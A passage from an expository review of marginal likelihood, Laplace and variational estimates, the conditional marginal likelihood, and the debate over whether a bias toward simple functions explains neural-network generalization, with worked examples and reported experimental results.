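Smith and Le could calculate H for logistic regression, but for the small Inception network in the random-label experiment, H would have 2.7 trillion entries. Researchers therefore simplify H as well, either by keeping only its diagonal or by keeping one block per layer and building each block from two much smaller matrices (the Kronecker-factored approximation).

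Even with an exact H, the Laplace estimate covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues give an example with observations drawn from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and standard deviation 1, where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Widening the prior lowers its density at each peak, but it also adds peaks because the sine function repeats, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it halves when α doubles. If α is 10π and the average observation lies between −1 and 1, there are 20 equally good peaks, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 20, or 3 nats.

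A neural network's posterior has many peaks. Reordering the units in a 40-unit hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ equivalent copies. Ignoring them lowers the estimated log marginal likelihood by 110 nats. We can correct for these copies because we can count them, but nobody knows how many distinct solutions a large network has.

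The Laplace estimate can also be inaccurate for the one peak it covers, because it uses only the height and curvature at the top. Suppose the likelihood of a single parameter is the average of a narrow peak of width 0.01 and a broad peak of width 1, with the same centre and height. The narrow peak determines almost all of the curvature, so under a flat prior the estimate is about 36 times too small.

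The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a cruder estimate that keeps only the terms that grow with the number of observations n, including a penalty of (k/2) ln n for a model with k parameters. It ignores the prior and penalizes every parameter equally, whatever its role. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, guessing at random among ten classes gives a log probability of −50,000 ln 10, or about −115,000. A network with more than about 21,300 parameters has a lower BIC score than random guessing, even if it fits every label perfectly. The penalty for the small Inception network is 8.9 million. In models with few parameters, BIC can err in the other direction, and Lotfi and colleagues report that it tends to choose models that are too flexible.

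### Counting the parameters that matter

The Laplace approximation and BIC both assume that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best weight setting. Neural networks often violate this assumption because many weight settings compute the same function. A lecture on Bayesian deep learning at the Technical University of Denmark uses a toy network to show that an approximation in weight space can assign high probability to one of two equivalent settings and low probability to the other.

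Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces k/2 in the penalty with a number λ that depends on the shape of the region of good settings. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a bowl with k directions, the width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2), and λ is k/2. After n observations, the settings that remain plausible are those within about 1/n of the minimum loss. The Occam factor is therefore roughly n^(−λ), which makes the penalty λ ln n.

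The model y = abx, with parameters a and b, shows the difference. If the true slope is zero, the best settings are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form a cross instead of a point. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form narrow strips along both arms, and their total area is proportional to √ε × ln(1/ε). This makes λ equal to 1/2, whereas k/2 is 1. The factor ln(1/ε) lowers the penalty by a further ln ln n.

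The table gives the penalties in nats when a and b have standard normal priors, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the best-fitting slope is zero.

| Observations | Exact penalty | λ ln n | BIC penalty, (k/2) ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

BIC's penalty is far too large here, while the Laplace approximation's is too small. The most probable setting is a = b = 0, where the loss has no curvature in any direction, so the Laplace penalty is zero for any number of observations.

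We can also compare y = abx with y = cx, which has a single parameter c with a standard normal prior. After 10,000 observations, the exact penalty is 3.2 for y = abx and 4.6 for y = cx. The model with more parameters has about four times the marginal likelihood, because the product of two standard normal numbers is close to zero more often than a single one is.

Singular learning theory also gives some support to the between-model claim. By the chain rule, the penalty is the sum of a model's excess losses on successive observations, and λ ln n grows by about λ/n with each one. If two models can both represent the truth, the one with the smaller λ will eventually have the higher marginal likelihood and the lower expected loss. However, this result applies to a fixed network with unlimited data. It leaves out constants that depend on the prior, which may be large at realistic sample sizes,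 and λ is very hard to calculate for a real network.

### The variational estimate

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution q that it fits by optimization. For any q,

log p(D|M) = [average of log p(D|w,M) under q − KL(q ‖ prior)] + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The bracketed term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is never higher than the log marginal likelihood, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Researchers adjust q to maximize the ELBO, and many also use the ELBO to tune the prior.

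The ELBO averages the fit over a region, so it depends less on the curvature at a single point than the Laplace estimate does. Optimizing it usually takes many passes through the training data, whereas the Laplace approximation can use an already trained network. The ELBO's accuracy also depends on how closely q can match the posterior. If the match is worse for one model than for another, the ELBO may rank them differently from the marginal likelihood.

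In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) proved that the assumed form of q can bias the tuning in either direction. They studied Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is available, and made q a Gaussian with a diagonal or low-rank covariance matrix. A diagonal matrix treats the weights as independent, while a low-rank matrix allows correlations but captures uncertainty in only a few directions.

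For example, suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, have standard normal priors, and we observe their sum 100 times with a noise variance of 1. The data determine the sum precisely but leave each weight uncertain, because a higher w₁ can offset a lower w₂.

| Form of q | Variance of w₁ | Variance of the predicted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (exact posterior) | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Diagonal | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
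| Low-rank, with rank 1 | 0.50 | about 0.00005 |

The diagonal q can't represent the offsetting, so it doubles the prediction's variance even though it greatly understates the uncertainty of each weight. When the ELBO is used to tune the noise level, this surplus variance counts as noise. The tuned model therefore treats too much of the data as noise, and Harvey and colleagues prove that this raises its training error. A low-rank q leaves out nearly all of the prediction's variance, so the tuned model treats too much of the data as signal and overfits.

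Adding a diagonal part to the low-rank matrix brings back the underfitting, though less as the rank rises. Even if the noise and signal levels start at their best values, one round of updates with a diagonal q increases the training error. The theorems cover only linear regression, but diagonal matrices are often used for deep networks because they take little compute. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which diagonal matrices made deep networks underfit too. They know of nobody who has used the purely low-rank form in practice.

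### Choosing networks by the Laplace estimate

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the best case for using an estimate in practice. Their method has two steps:

1. During training, pause every few passes through the data, calculate the Laplace estimate, and adjust the prior precision of each layer to raise it.
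2. After training several architectures this way, choose the one with the highest estimate.

The method needs no validation data. With the Kronecker-factored approximation, it takes about twice as long as an ordinary training run. In that time, cross-validation could try only two combinations of hyperparameter values. The method can tune up to about 400 hyperparameters in a residual network.

The first step worked well on images. The table compares test accuracy for networks tuned by cross-validation and networks tuned by two versions of the Laplace estimate.

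| Dataset and network | Cross-validation | Kronecker-factored estimate | Diagonal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.22% | 98.38% | 97.05% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.40% | 99.46% | 99.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.09% | 89.83% | 85.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.39% | 92.06% | 91.69% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.73% | 86.11% | 85.82% |

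The Kronecker-factored version had higher accuracy than cross-validation in every case, though most of the cross-validation figures come from earlier work by Immer and others. The diagonal version worked for convolutional and residual networks but did worse than cross-validation for fully connected ones. When the residual network was also trained on altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was about the same with both methods, but its predicted probabilities were still better with the tuned prior.

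The method matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression datasets. It did much worse on the yacht dataset, where Immer and colleagues' most complete version of H gave an average test loss of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for cross-validation. The Kronecker-factored version reached 1.48, so calculating the curvature in more detail doesn't necessarily give better results.

For the second step, they compared about 40 architectures on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they varied the width of convolutional and residual networks from 2 to 64 and the depth from 1 to 110. The rank correlation between the estimate and test accuracy was 97% on both, where 100% would mean identical rankings. On Fashion-MNIST it was 69%, probably because the estimate was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

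Some of the 97% correlation may come from fit alone. A network of width 2 is too small to fit CIFAR-10 well, so its training loss would already put it near the bottom of the ranking. The correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are close to the true marginal likelihoods. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the two versions of the estimate differ by 0.39 nats per image, or about 19,600 nats over the training set, while the Kronecker-factored estimates for the convolutional and residual networks differ by only 12,500 nats. This comparison is rough because the networks were tuned separately with each version, but it suggests that the errors are larger than the differences between architectures. Both versions still ranked the residual network higher, so the errors may have been similar enough for the two architectures to leave their order unchanged.

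### Twenty-five architectures with fixed priors

Immer and colleagues wrote that after training, "we only need to choose the model with a higher value" of the estimated marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues tested this advice by rebuilding the experiment with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the Kronecker-factored estimate but compared the networks at several fixed prior precisions instead of tuning the precision. They measured accuracy by averaging the predictions of 20 networks drawn from the Laplace approximation.

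At a precision of 100, the networks with higher estimates tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell through 0.1 to 0.001, the rank correlation became increasingly negative, so the network with the highest estimate would usually have been one of the less accurate ones. Yet the precision had little effect on the networks' accuracy. The results were similar for the accuracy of the single trained network instead of the average.

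The Laplace formula explains why the ranking is so sensitive. Lowering τ from 100 to 0.001 adds ½ ln 100,000, or about 5.8 nats, to the penalty for every direction in which the curvature is far above 100. If a network has 20,000 such directions, the penalty grows by about 115,000 nats, which equals the difference in log-likelihood between fitting all of CIFAR-10's training labels perfectly and guessing at random. At low precision, the penalty for well-determined directions can therefore outweigh any difference in fit, and larger networks tend to have more of these directions.

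Lotfi and colleagues also found that the estimate favored small networks when they compared six architectures, from LeNet with 62,006 parameters to VGG19 with 20 million. They used the diagonal estimate and training sets of 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The estimate correlated positively with the quality of the predicted test probabilities for small training sets and negatively for large ones.

The 25-architecture experiment didn't test the whole of Immer and colleagues' method, because it fixed the precision, which the method tunes as its first step. When Lotfi and colleagues restored the tuning, it selected high precisions and the overall correlation became positive again. With one precision for the whole network, however, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks and became positive only when the residual networks were included. Tuning a separate precision for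 each layer worked better, as MacKay had also found in 1992. But there is no general rule for how many settings to tune, and tuning too many can overfit the prior.

It is also unclear what giving two architectures the same prior would mean. Fortuin, one of Immer's co-authors, argues in the March 2026 slides *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* that no common measure of simplicity exists for models of different classes, including different neural network architectures. A prior has meaning only for the parameters it describes. A precision of 0.1 may favour one kind of function in a convolutional network and another in a residual network, so using the same precision for both doesn't make the comparison neutral.

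### Is the estimate to blame?

Lotfi and colleagues give two reasons for the reversed rankings. Marginal likelihood itself penalizes wide priors, and the Laplace approximation is especially sensitive to the width of the prior and the number of parameters. The second reason probably explains most of the decline at low precision, at least for the convolutional networks.

These networks use ReLU units, so widening the spread of the random weights barely changes which classes a random network predicts. It mainly makes the outputs larger and the predictions more confident. The weights have a standard deviation of about 3.2 at a precision of 0.1 and about 32 at a precision of 0.001. With weights this large, a random network assigns a probability close to 1 to one class for nearly every image. The exact marginal likelihood at both precisions should therefore be close to P(S), the probability that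 a random network classifies every training image correctly. But the Laplace penalty grows by 2.3 nats for every well-determined direction as the precision falls from 0.1 to 0.001. A further decline in the rankings at precisions below 0.1 would then be an error in the Laplace estimate.

This argument doesn't cover residual networks, where part of the signal bypasses the weights and so doesn't grow with them. It also doesn't cover the change from a precision of 100 to 0.1, because at 100 the weights are small enough that a random network's predictions are uncertain. Some of that change may occur in the exact marginal likelihood, which can misrank simpler models.

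Estimates based on functions instead of parameters have given more consistent results. Valle-Pérez and Louis found that their Gaussian-process estimate of P(S) followed test error across architectures, with some scatter. In a doctoral thesis, Shuofeng Zhang shows that changing the optimizer, or rescaling the parameters in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged, can arbitrarily alter common measures of flatness, which depend on the same kind of curvature as the Laplace penalty. Zhang also tested whether popular predictors of generalization stayed consistent as the training set grew, as training continued after a perfect fit, and as the data became harder. Many failed, but one based on the Gaussian-process marginal likelihood remained stable.

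Gaussian-process estimates treat every network as infinitely wide, so they can't settle the disagreement over the 25 architectures, many of which differ in width. Nobody has a reliable marginal likelihood for these finite networks, so we can't say exactly how much of the misranking comes from the estimate. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence against the between-model claim, and the 97% correlation is only weak evidence for it. The negative correlations are still a good reason not to choose architectures by a Laplace estimate with an arbitrary fixed prior.

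## The conditional marginal likelihood as a repair

Early predictions often cause marginal likelihood to select the wrong model, so an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Lotfi and colleagues do this with the conditional marginal likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the later part of the training data after updating on the earlier part.

### Leaving out the early predictions

If D<m stands for the first m − 1 observations and D≥m for the rest, the logarithm of the conditional marginal likelihood is

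log p(D≥m | D<m) = Σ log p(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁), for i = m to n

This is the usual sum of predictions without its first m − 1 terms. It is also a marginal likelihood in its own right:

p(D≥m | D<m) = ∫ p(D≥m | w) p(w | D<m) dw

The posterior after the first m − 1 observations replaces the prior, so those observations can help correct a vague or misplaced prior before scoring begins. Setting m = 1 gives the ordinary marginal likelihood, and setting m = n scores only the last prediction.

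The three priors for an unknown mean illustrate the difference. Suppose again that the 20 observations average 1, and that each half does too. The scores are in nats, relative to the widest prior.

| Prior for the mean | All 20 observations | Last 10, given the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 10 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre 2, standard deviation 0.3 | +4.3 | −0.8 |

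The first two priors lead to nearly identical predictions, and they now tie. The misplaced prior, which predicts worst, comes last.

The conditional marginal likelihood is also easier to estimate. Random draws from a network's prior almost never fit the training data, but draws from a posterior based on most of the data usually fit the rest fairly well. However, the score depends on which observations come first, whereas the ordinary marginal likelihood is the same in any order. Lotfi and colleagues average over several random orderings, or use a single split when the data set is large.

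### Forerunners in statistics

Berger and Pericchi introduced a similar score in 1996, the intrinsic Bayes factor, to remove the arbitrary constant from the marginal likelihoods of models with improper priors. They set aside the smallest sample that turns the improper prior into a proper posterior, and compared the models on the remaining data. The constant appears in both p(D) and p(D<m), so it cancels in their ratio.

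Fong and Holmes reach the same formula from their theorem that marginal likelihood averages cross-validation scores over held-out sets of every size. They point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They suggest a "preparatory" phase, in which the model learns from 10% or 50% of the data before scoring starts, and average the score over many random splits.

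They tested this on 100 noisy points from a straight line, comparing constant, linear and quadratic models. The table shows log scores for two prior variances on the slope and the quadratic coefficient. The conditional scores leave out the 10 observations used for conditioning and are rescaled to 100 predictions.

| Model | Marginal, variance 1 | Marginal, variance 10,000 | Conditional, variance 1 | Conditional, variance 10,000 |
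|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.80 |
| Straight line | −156.26 | −160.81 | −150.77 | −150.91 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −151.90 | −152.30 |

With the wider prior, the constant wrongly gets the higher marginal likelihood, while the straight line still gets the higher conditional score. Fong and Holmes found something similar when they tested whether a measure of family history helps to predict diabetes, using data on 332 people. When they made the prior variance ten times as large, marginal likelihood no longer favoured including the measure, though the posterior for its coefficient looked the same. Including it still raised the conditional score by about 1.4 nats.

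Fong and Holmes wanted a score less sensitive to the prior, whereas Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms because these have little to do with how the trained model will predict.

### Scoring held-out points together

A conditional marginal likelihood resembles an ordinary validation loss, for which one trains on part of the data and scores predictions for the rest. Unlike validation loss, it scores the held-out points jointly rather than one at a time.

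Lotfi and colleagues give an example with two equally probable parameter settings and two held-out points. The first setting gives the points probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Each point has an average probability of 0.5, so scoring the points separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The joint probability is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.09.

The chain rule explains the gap. The model gives the first point a probability of 0.5 and then updates on it, which raises the weight of the second setting to 0.9. That setting predicts the second point badly, so its probability falls to 0.18. If one setting had instead given both points 0.9 and the other had given both 0.1, the same update would have raised the second point's probability, and the joint probability would have been 0.41. A joint score therefore depends on how the model would update on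 the held-out points, as well as on its current predictions for them. A single trained network has no posterior to update, so its joint and separate scores are the same.

### Tests on simple models

In the wave example, where marginal likelihood preferred the order-3 model to the more accurate order-9 model, Lotfi and colleagues report that the conditional score reverses the ranking. With m = 85 and 200 random orderings, they give 28.9 for order 9 and 11.45 for order 3. The 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it equals the order-9 model's full log marginal likelihood, and 16 held-out points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 can't score more than about 22. The reversal is still credible, because the order-9 model predicts better on average once it has seen about 50 points. Another order-9 model, whose prior matched the true process, did well on both scores.

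The conditional score also helped in the Gaussian-process test where the model's noise level was set to twice the true value. Marginal likelihood was highest where test predictions were worst, but the conditional score, which conditioned on 45 of the 50 points, followed the test results closely. It didn't help with the length scale. Tuning the length scale by either score produced functions that were too smooth, because it ignored uncertainty about the length scale's value.

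### Results for neural networks

Laplace estimates of the marginal likelihood had ranked the 25 convolutional and residual networks by accuracy either correctly or backwards, depending on the prior precision. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy at every precision tested, from 100 down to one millionth on CIFAR-100. For the six architectures, it also, unlike the estimated marginal likelihood, correlated positively with the quality of the predicted probabilities at every training-set size.

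The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. Their conditional scores understated their accuracy because the networks were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence didn't match how often they were right. A few very confident mistakes can sharply lower a probability score without much effect on accuracy. When Lotfi and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which softens a network's predicted probabilities by a common factor, the correlation improved. The exceptions also appeared when they replaced the Laplace approximation with a method that samples networks by adding noise to gradient descent, so the approximation probably wasn't the cause.

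These experiments don't show that joint scoring is useful. The researchers trained each network on 80% of the training images, used 5% to tune how widely the Laplace approximation spread its samples, and scored 20 sampled networks on the remaining 15%. On CIFAR-100, the validation loss of the averaged predictions tracked accuracy about as well as the conditional score did. The validation loss of the single trained network did much worse, and across all the architectures it tended to be lower for less accurate networks. The conditional score's advantage over the single network's loss therefore seems to come from averaging over networks.

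It is also unclear to what extent the computed score was joint. An average of 20 probabilities can't be less than a twentieth of the largest, so a joint log score based on 20 networks is within ln 20, or 3 nats, of the best network's score. Over 7,500 held-out images, that is 0.0004 nats per image. A joint score would therefore almost equal the validation loss of the best of the 20 networks, but the reported score behaved like the validation loss of the average. The paper's appendix describes the score as the log predictive likelihood of the held-out images under an average of 20 networks, which could mean either a joint score or a per-image one.

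### Tuning deep kernels

Lotfi and colleagues consider deep kernel learning the most important practical use of the conditional marginal likelihood. In this method, thousands of network weights count as settings of the prior. For regression, both the conditional and the ordinary marginal likelihood can be calculated exactly, so one can tune the weights by following the gradient of either.

On standard regression datasets with 100 to 700 training points, tuning by the conditional score gave lower test error than tuning by marginal likelihood when data were scarce, and the gap closed as the training set grew. One would expect this if tuning by marginal likelihood caused underfitting, which more data reduces. Conditioning on a larger share of the data generally helped, and the main experiments used 90%.

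They also tested models on a task related to the one the models were tuned on. One group of models learned from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and then classified characters from another collection, EMNIST. Another group estimated the direction unfamiliar people were facing. The table gives averages over ten runs with standard errors.

| Task and kernel | Tuned by conditional score | Tuned by marginal likelihood |
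|---|---|---|
| Characters, cosine (accuracy) | 75.34% ± 0.35 | 73.06% ± 2.36 |
| Characters, normalized cosine (accuracy) | 76.03% ± 0.57 | 75.06% ± 1.10 |
| Characters, linear (accuracy) | 75.64% ± 0.38 | 75.97% ± 0.70 |
| Head pose, radial basis function (squared error) | 0.066 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Head pose, spectral (squared error) | 0.076 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |

The conditional score did better in four of the five comparisons, but every difference is smaller than its standard error. The regression results are better evidence. Neither score prevents overfitting when there are thousands of settings to tune, because tuning by the conditional score still fits the held-out points.

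### Kirsch's criticism

Kirsch argues that the conditional score can fail in the same way as marginal likelihood. The score adds up losses over the last part of the learning curve, while generalization depends on the loss at the end of the curve. The average loss per point and the loss on the next point converge with unlimited data, but with limited data they can differ, and even rank models differently, when the model whose prior suits the data is also the one further from the truth.

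Suppose a simple model has a loss of 0.30 nats on every observation, and a flexible model has a loss of 0.20 + 10/i nats on the i-th. The flexible model predicts better after 100 observations. With 150 observations, its loss on the next one will be about 0.27 nats. But if we condition on the first 50 and score the other 100, the simple model's total loss is still 0.9 nats lower. If we condition on the first 75 instead, the flexible model's total is 0.6 nats lower. The right number of observations to condition on depends on where the loss curves cross, which we usually don't know in advance.

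Moving m close to n avoids this problem. When m = n, the score averaged over orderings becomes leave-one-out cross-validation, so joint and separate scoring are the same. Fong and Holmes advise against going that far, because leave-one-out scores penalize unnecessary complexity too little. In their straight-line example with a prior variance of 1, the true model's lead over the quadratic shrinks from 1.13 nats to 0.16 when the preparatory share of the data rises from 10% to 90%. This matters for identifying the true model, but much less for making good predictions.

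Kirsch returned to the subject in a 2024 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, questioning how applicable and effective the conditional score is in deep learning. In the expanded version of their paper, Lotfi and colleagues address the related complaint that the score is "just" cross-validation. They don't consider the resemblance a weakness, since they aimed to show that a small change to marginal likelihood aligns it more closely with generalization. They add that the conditional score is more practical than standard cross-validation for tuning many settings by gradient. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a tool, but it doesn't address Kirsch's point about limited data.

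### Held-out prediction and the original prior

The conditional marginal likelihood improves on the marginal likelihood by ignoring how well the original prior predicted the early data. For labels without noise, it equals P(S)/P(S<m), where S<m is the early part of the training set S. This is the probability that a function drawn from the prior fits the later labels, given that it fits the early ones. Suppose the functions that fit the early labels have a total prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and half of that belongs to functions that also fit the later labels. The conditional marginal likelihood is then 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the total were a thousand times larger, as long as half of it belonged to functions that also fit the later labels.

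A high conditional score therefore shows that the model predicts well after learning from the early data, as a good validation result would. In a Bayesian model, it also means that, among the functions that fit the early data, the prior favours those that also predict the later data correctly. But the within-model claim is supposed to explain that fact, and the explanation has to come from evidence about the prior itself, such as the experiments that sample random networks or weaken their bias towards simple functions.

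## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization

The within-model claim rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Many functions fit the training data equally well.
2. A network is much more likely to learn some of these functions than others.
3. The functions it is likely to learn are simple.
4. Simple functions predict new data well.

Many functions fit the same training data. A network that can memorize random labels could also fit the true training labels and assign arbitrary labels to all other inputs.

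There is also good evidence that networks are strongly biased toward some of the functions that fit the training data. Random parameters produce some functions vastly more often than others, and in small networks training finds functions in roughly the same proportions. Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew random parameters until a network fitted the training data, without any gradient training. The resulting networks generalized competitively with trained ones, so their bias toward good solutions can't have come from an optimizer.

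Most of the direct evidence that the preferred functions are simple comes from small networks, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in language models. They generated a million binary sequences of length ten from untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to produce it, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences were exponentially more common. They also tested the trained GPT-3 on number sequences that follow arithmetic rules, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest rule for it, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did.

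The main disagreement is about whether, and why, simple functions predict well.

### No preference suits every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no method of choosing among functions that fit the data works for all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three others, and three errors in the remaining one. A rule that expects past patterns to continue therefore has the same average error across the eight histories as a rule that expects them to reverse.

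Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. The uniform prior of model F in the twelve-input example amounts to the same assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion that every algorithm that uses only data does badly on some problem where another algorithm does well.

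Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved a more precise result for kernel regression, a method equivalent to training certain infinitely wide networks. They defined the learnability of a target function as its average overlap with the function learned from examples of it. The total learnability over a complete set of orthogonal target functions can't exceed the number of training examples, and it equals that number when there is no regularization.

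Suppose there are ten possible inputs, and so ten orthogonal functions, and four training examples. One kernel might give four of the functions a learnability close to 1 and the other six a learnability close to 0. Another might give all ten a learnability of 0.4, and the expected squared error on each would then be at least 36% of the error from always predicting zero. Changing the kernel only moves learnability from some functions to others. This law also held approximately for the wide finite networks that Simon and colleagues trained.

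If a network predicts well on photographs, it must favor functions that suit photographs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that appealing to simplicity does not explain this match.

### The explanatory gap

In classical learning theory, the relevant kind of simplicity is the limited capacity of a whole class of functions. Limited capacity keeps training error close to true error for any source of data, and the proof doesn't assume that simple functions are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't even require the functions in the class to be simple.

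For example, we could create 1,000 functions, each by flipping a coin to label every possible image. None of these functions would have a short description. But with 50,000 training examples, we could be 95% confident that none of them has an expected error more than about 1 percentage point above its training error. This guarantee holds because there are only 1,000 functions.

The newer accounts instead appeal to a property of the individual function a network learns, such as smoothness, small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any such property to good prediction in the way classical theory links limited capacity to a small gap between training error and true error. Some bounds use the size of the learned network's weights, but they work by treating the network as a member of the class of all networks with weights up to that size.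 These bounds are also usually vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

The claim that simple functions predict well is an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simplicity" hides this by making the assumption look like an ordinary use of Occam's razor.

Their comparison is fair as long as we remember that the classical theory limits only the gap between training error and true error, and both can be high. On real images of two classes, our 1,000 coin-flip functions would all have errors of about 50%. To explain a low error, a classical theorist must make an assumption about the data too, namely that the function class contains a good function. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that classical theory can explain the small gap without such an assumption, while the newer accounts need one from the start.

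However, classical theory can't easily fill the gap for deep networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives examples of overparameterized classifiers for which any guarantee that covers a whole class of functions at once is nearly vacuous. This is true even if the class contains only functions that training finds, all of which have very low test error. These functions have decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities, which are enough to make the guarantee nearly vacuous.

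### Simple in which language?

It is also unclear what makes an individual function simple. Counting parameters doesn't work, as the family sin(αx) shows. It has one parameter, α. Suppose we label an input x "yes" if sin(αx) is positive and "no" if it is negative. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting α = 101π gives the labels "yes", "no", "yes". We can get any other combination by changing the digits of α/π:

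α = π × (1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over every i for which the input 10⁻ⁱ should be "no")

The same formula works for a thousand inputs or a million, so this one-parameter family has unlimited capacity.

Description length handles this example better. To fit n arbitrary labels in this way, α/π needs about n binary digits, so writing it down takes about as much space as listing the labels. But the length of a description depends on the language. In the twelve-input example, ten labels were known to be "yes" and two were unknown. Suppose a language replaces "yes" and "no" with two other words. "Yep" means "yes" for the first ten inputs and "no" for the last two, and "nope" means the opposite. In this language, "always yep" is a short description, while the function we call "always yes" needs a longer one, "yep for the first ten inputs, then nope".

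We can build a copy of model M that gives half its prior to "always yep" and "always nope" and spreads the other half evenly over all functions. The copy has the same marginal likelihood as M, about 0.25, because "always yep" fits the ten known labels just as well. But M predicts "yes" for the eleventh input with 99.9% probability, and the copy predicts "no" with the same probability. Each model prefers functions that are simple in its own language. This is an example of a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s, that past data always contain several patterns that lead to different predictions.

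Wilson answers with the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the complexity of any object by at most the length of the shortest program that translates between the two. He estimates that such a translator would be a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with terabytes of data.

This answer is good for very large data sets but weaker for small ones. A one-kilobyte translator can change a function's prior probability by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. In the countable-hypothesis bound, 8,000 bits alone give a penalty of about 24 percentage points with 50,000 examples, but less than 0.01 points with a trillion. The theorem also doesn't help choose between "yes" and "yep" for inputs that never appear in the data, since no amount of data about other inputs can settle that choice.

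The functions that are simple for a network also differ from those that are simple to write in an ordinary programming language. Computing parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, takes one line of code. But Simon and colleagues extended an earlier proof that parity is hard to learn for rotation-invariant kernels, which include those of many wide, fully connected networks. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does only a limited amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. Fortuin concludes that simplicity is always relative to a prior or a system of representation. A full explanation would therefore have to show why the functions that are simple for a network suit the data.

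### The case from compressible data

In reply to the charge that the preference for simplicity is unsupported, Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues first argue that the countable-hypothesis bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, even a wrong one. If a trained network fits its data and compresses to a small enough file, its expected error is probably low.

The second part is that real data are highly compressible, in ways that networks favour. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, the same program compressed it only to 837 megabytes. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the compressed sizes were 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 gigabytes after. These differences show that the order of the data contains structure.

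Labels can be compressible too. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. A classifier therefore compresses the labels if it saves more bits than it takes to describe the classifier itself. Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels are almost certainly incompressible, so any classifier that predicts them better than guessing must be large enough to cancel the saving.

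Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier whose average loss on them is 10% below that of guessing must take up about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. With twice as many labels, it would need to be twice as large. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried to well below the length of a plain list, even counting the size of the network. This compression rules out the uniform distribution that Wolpert's theorem assumes.

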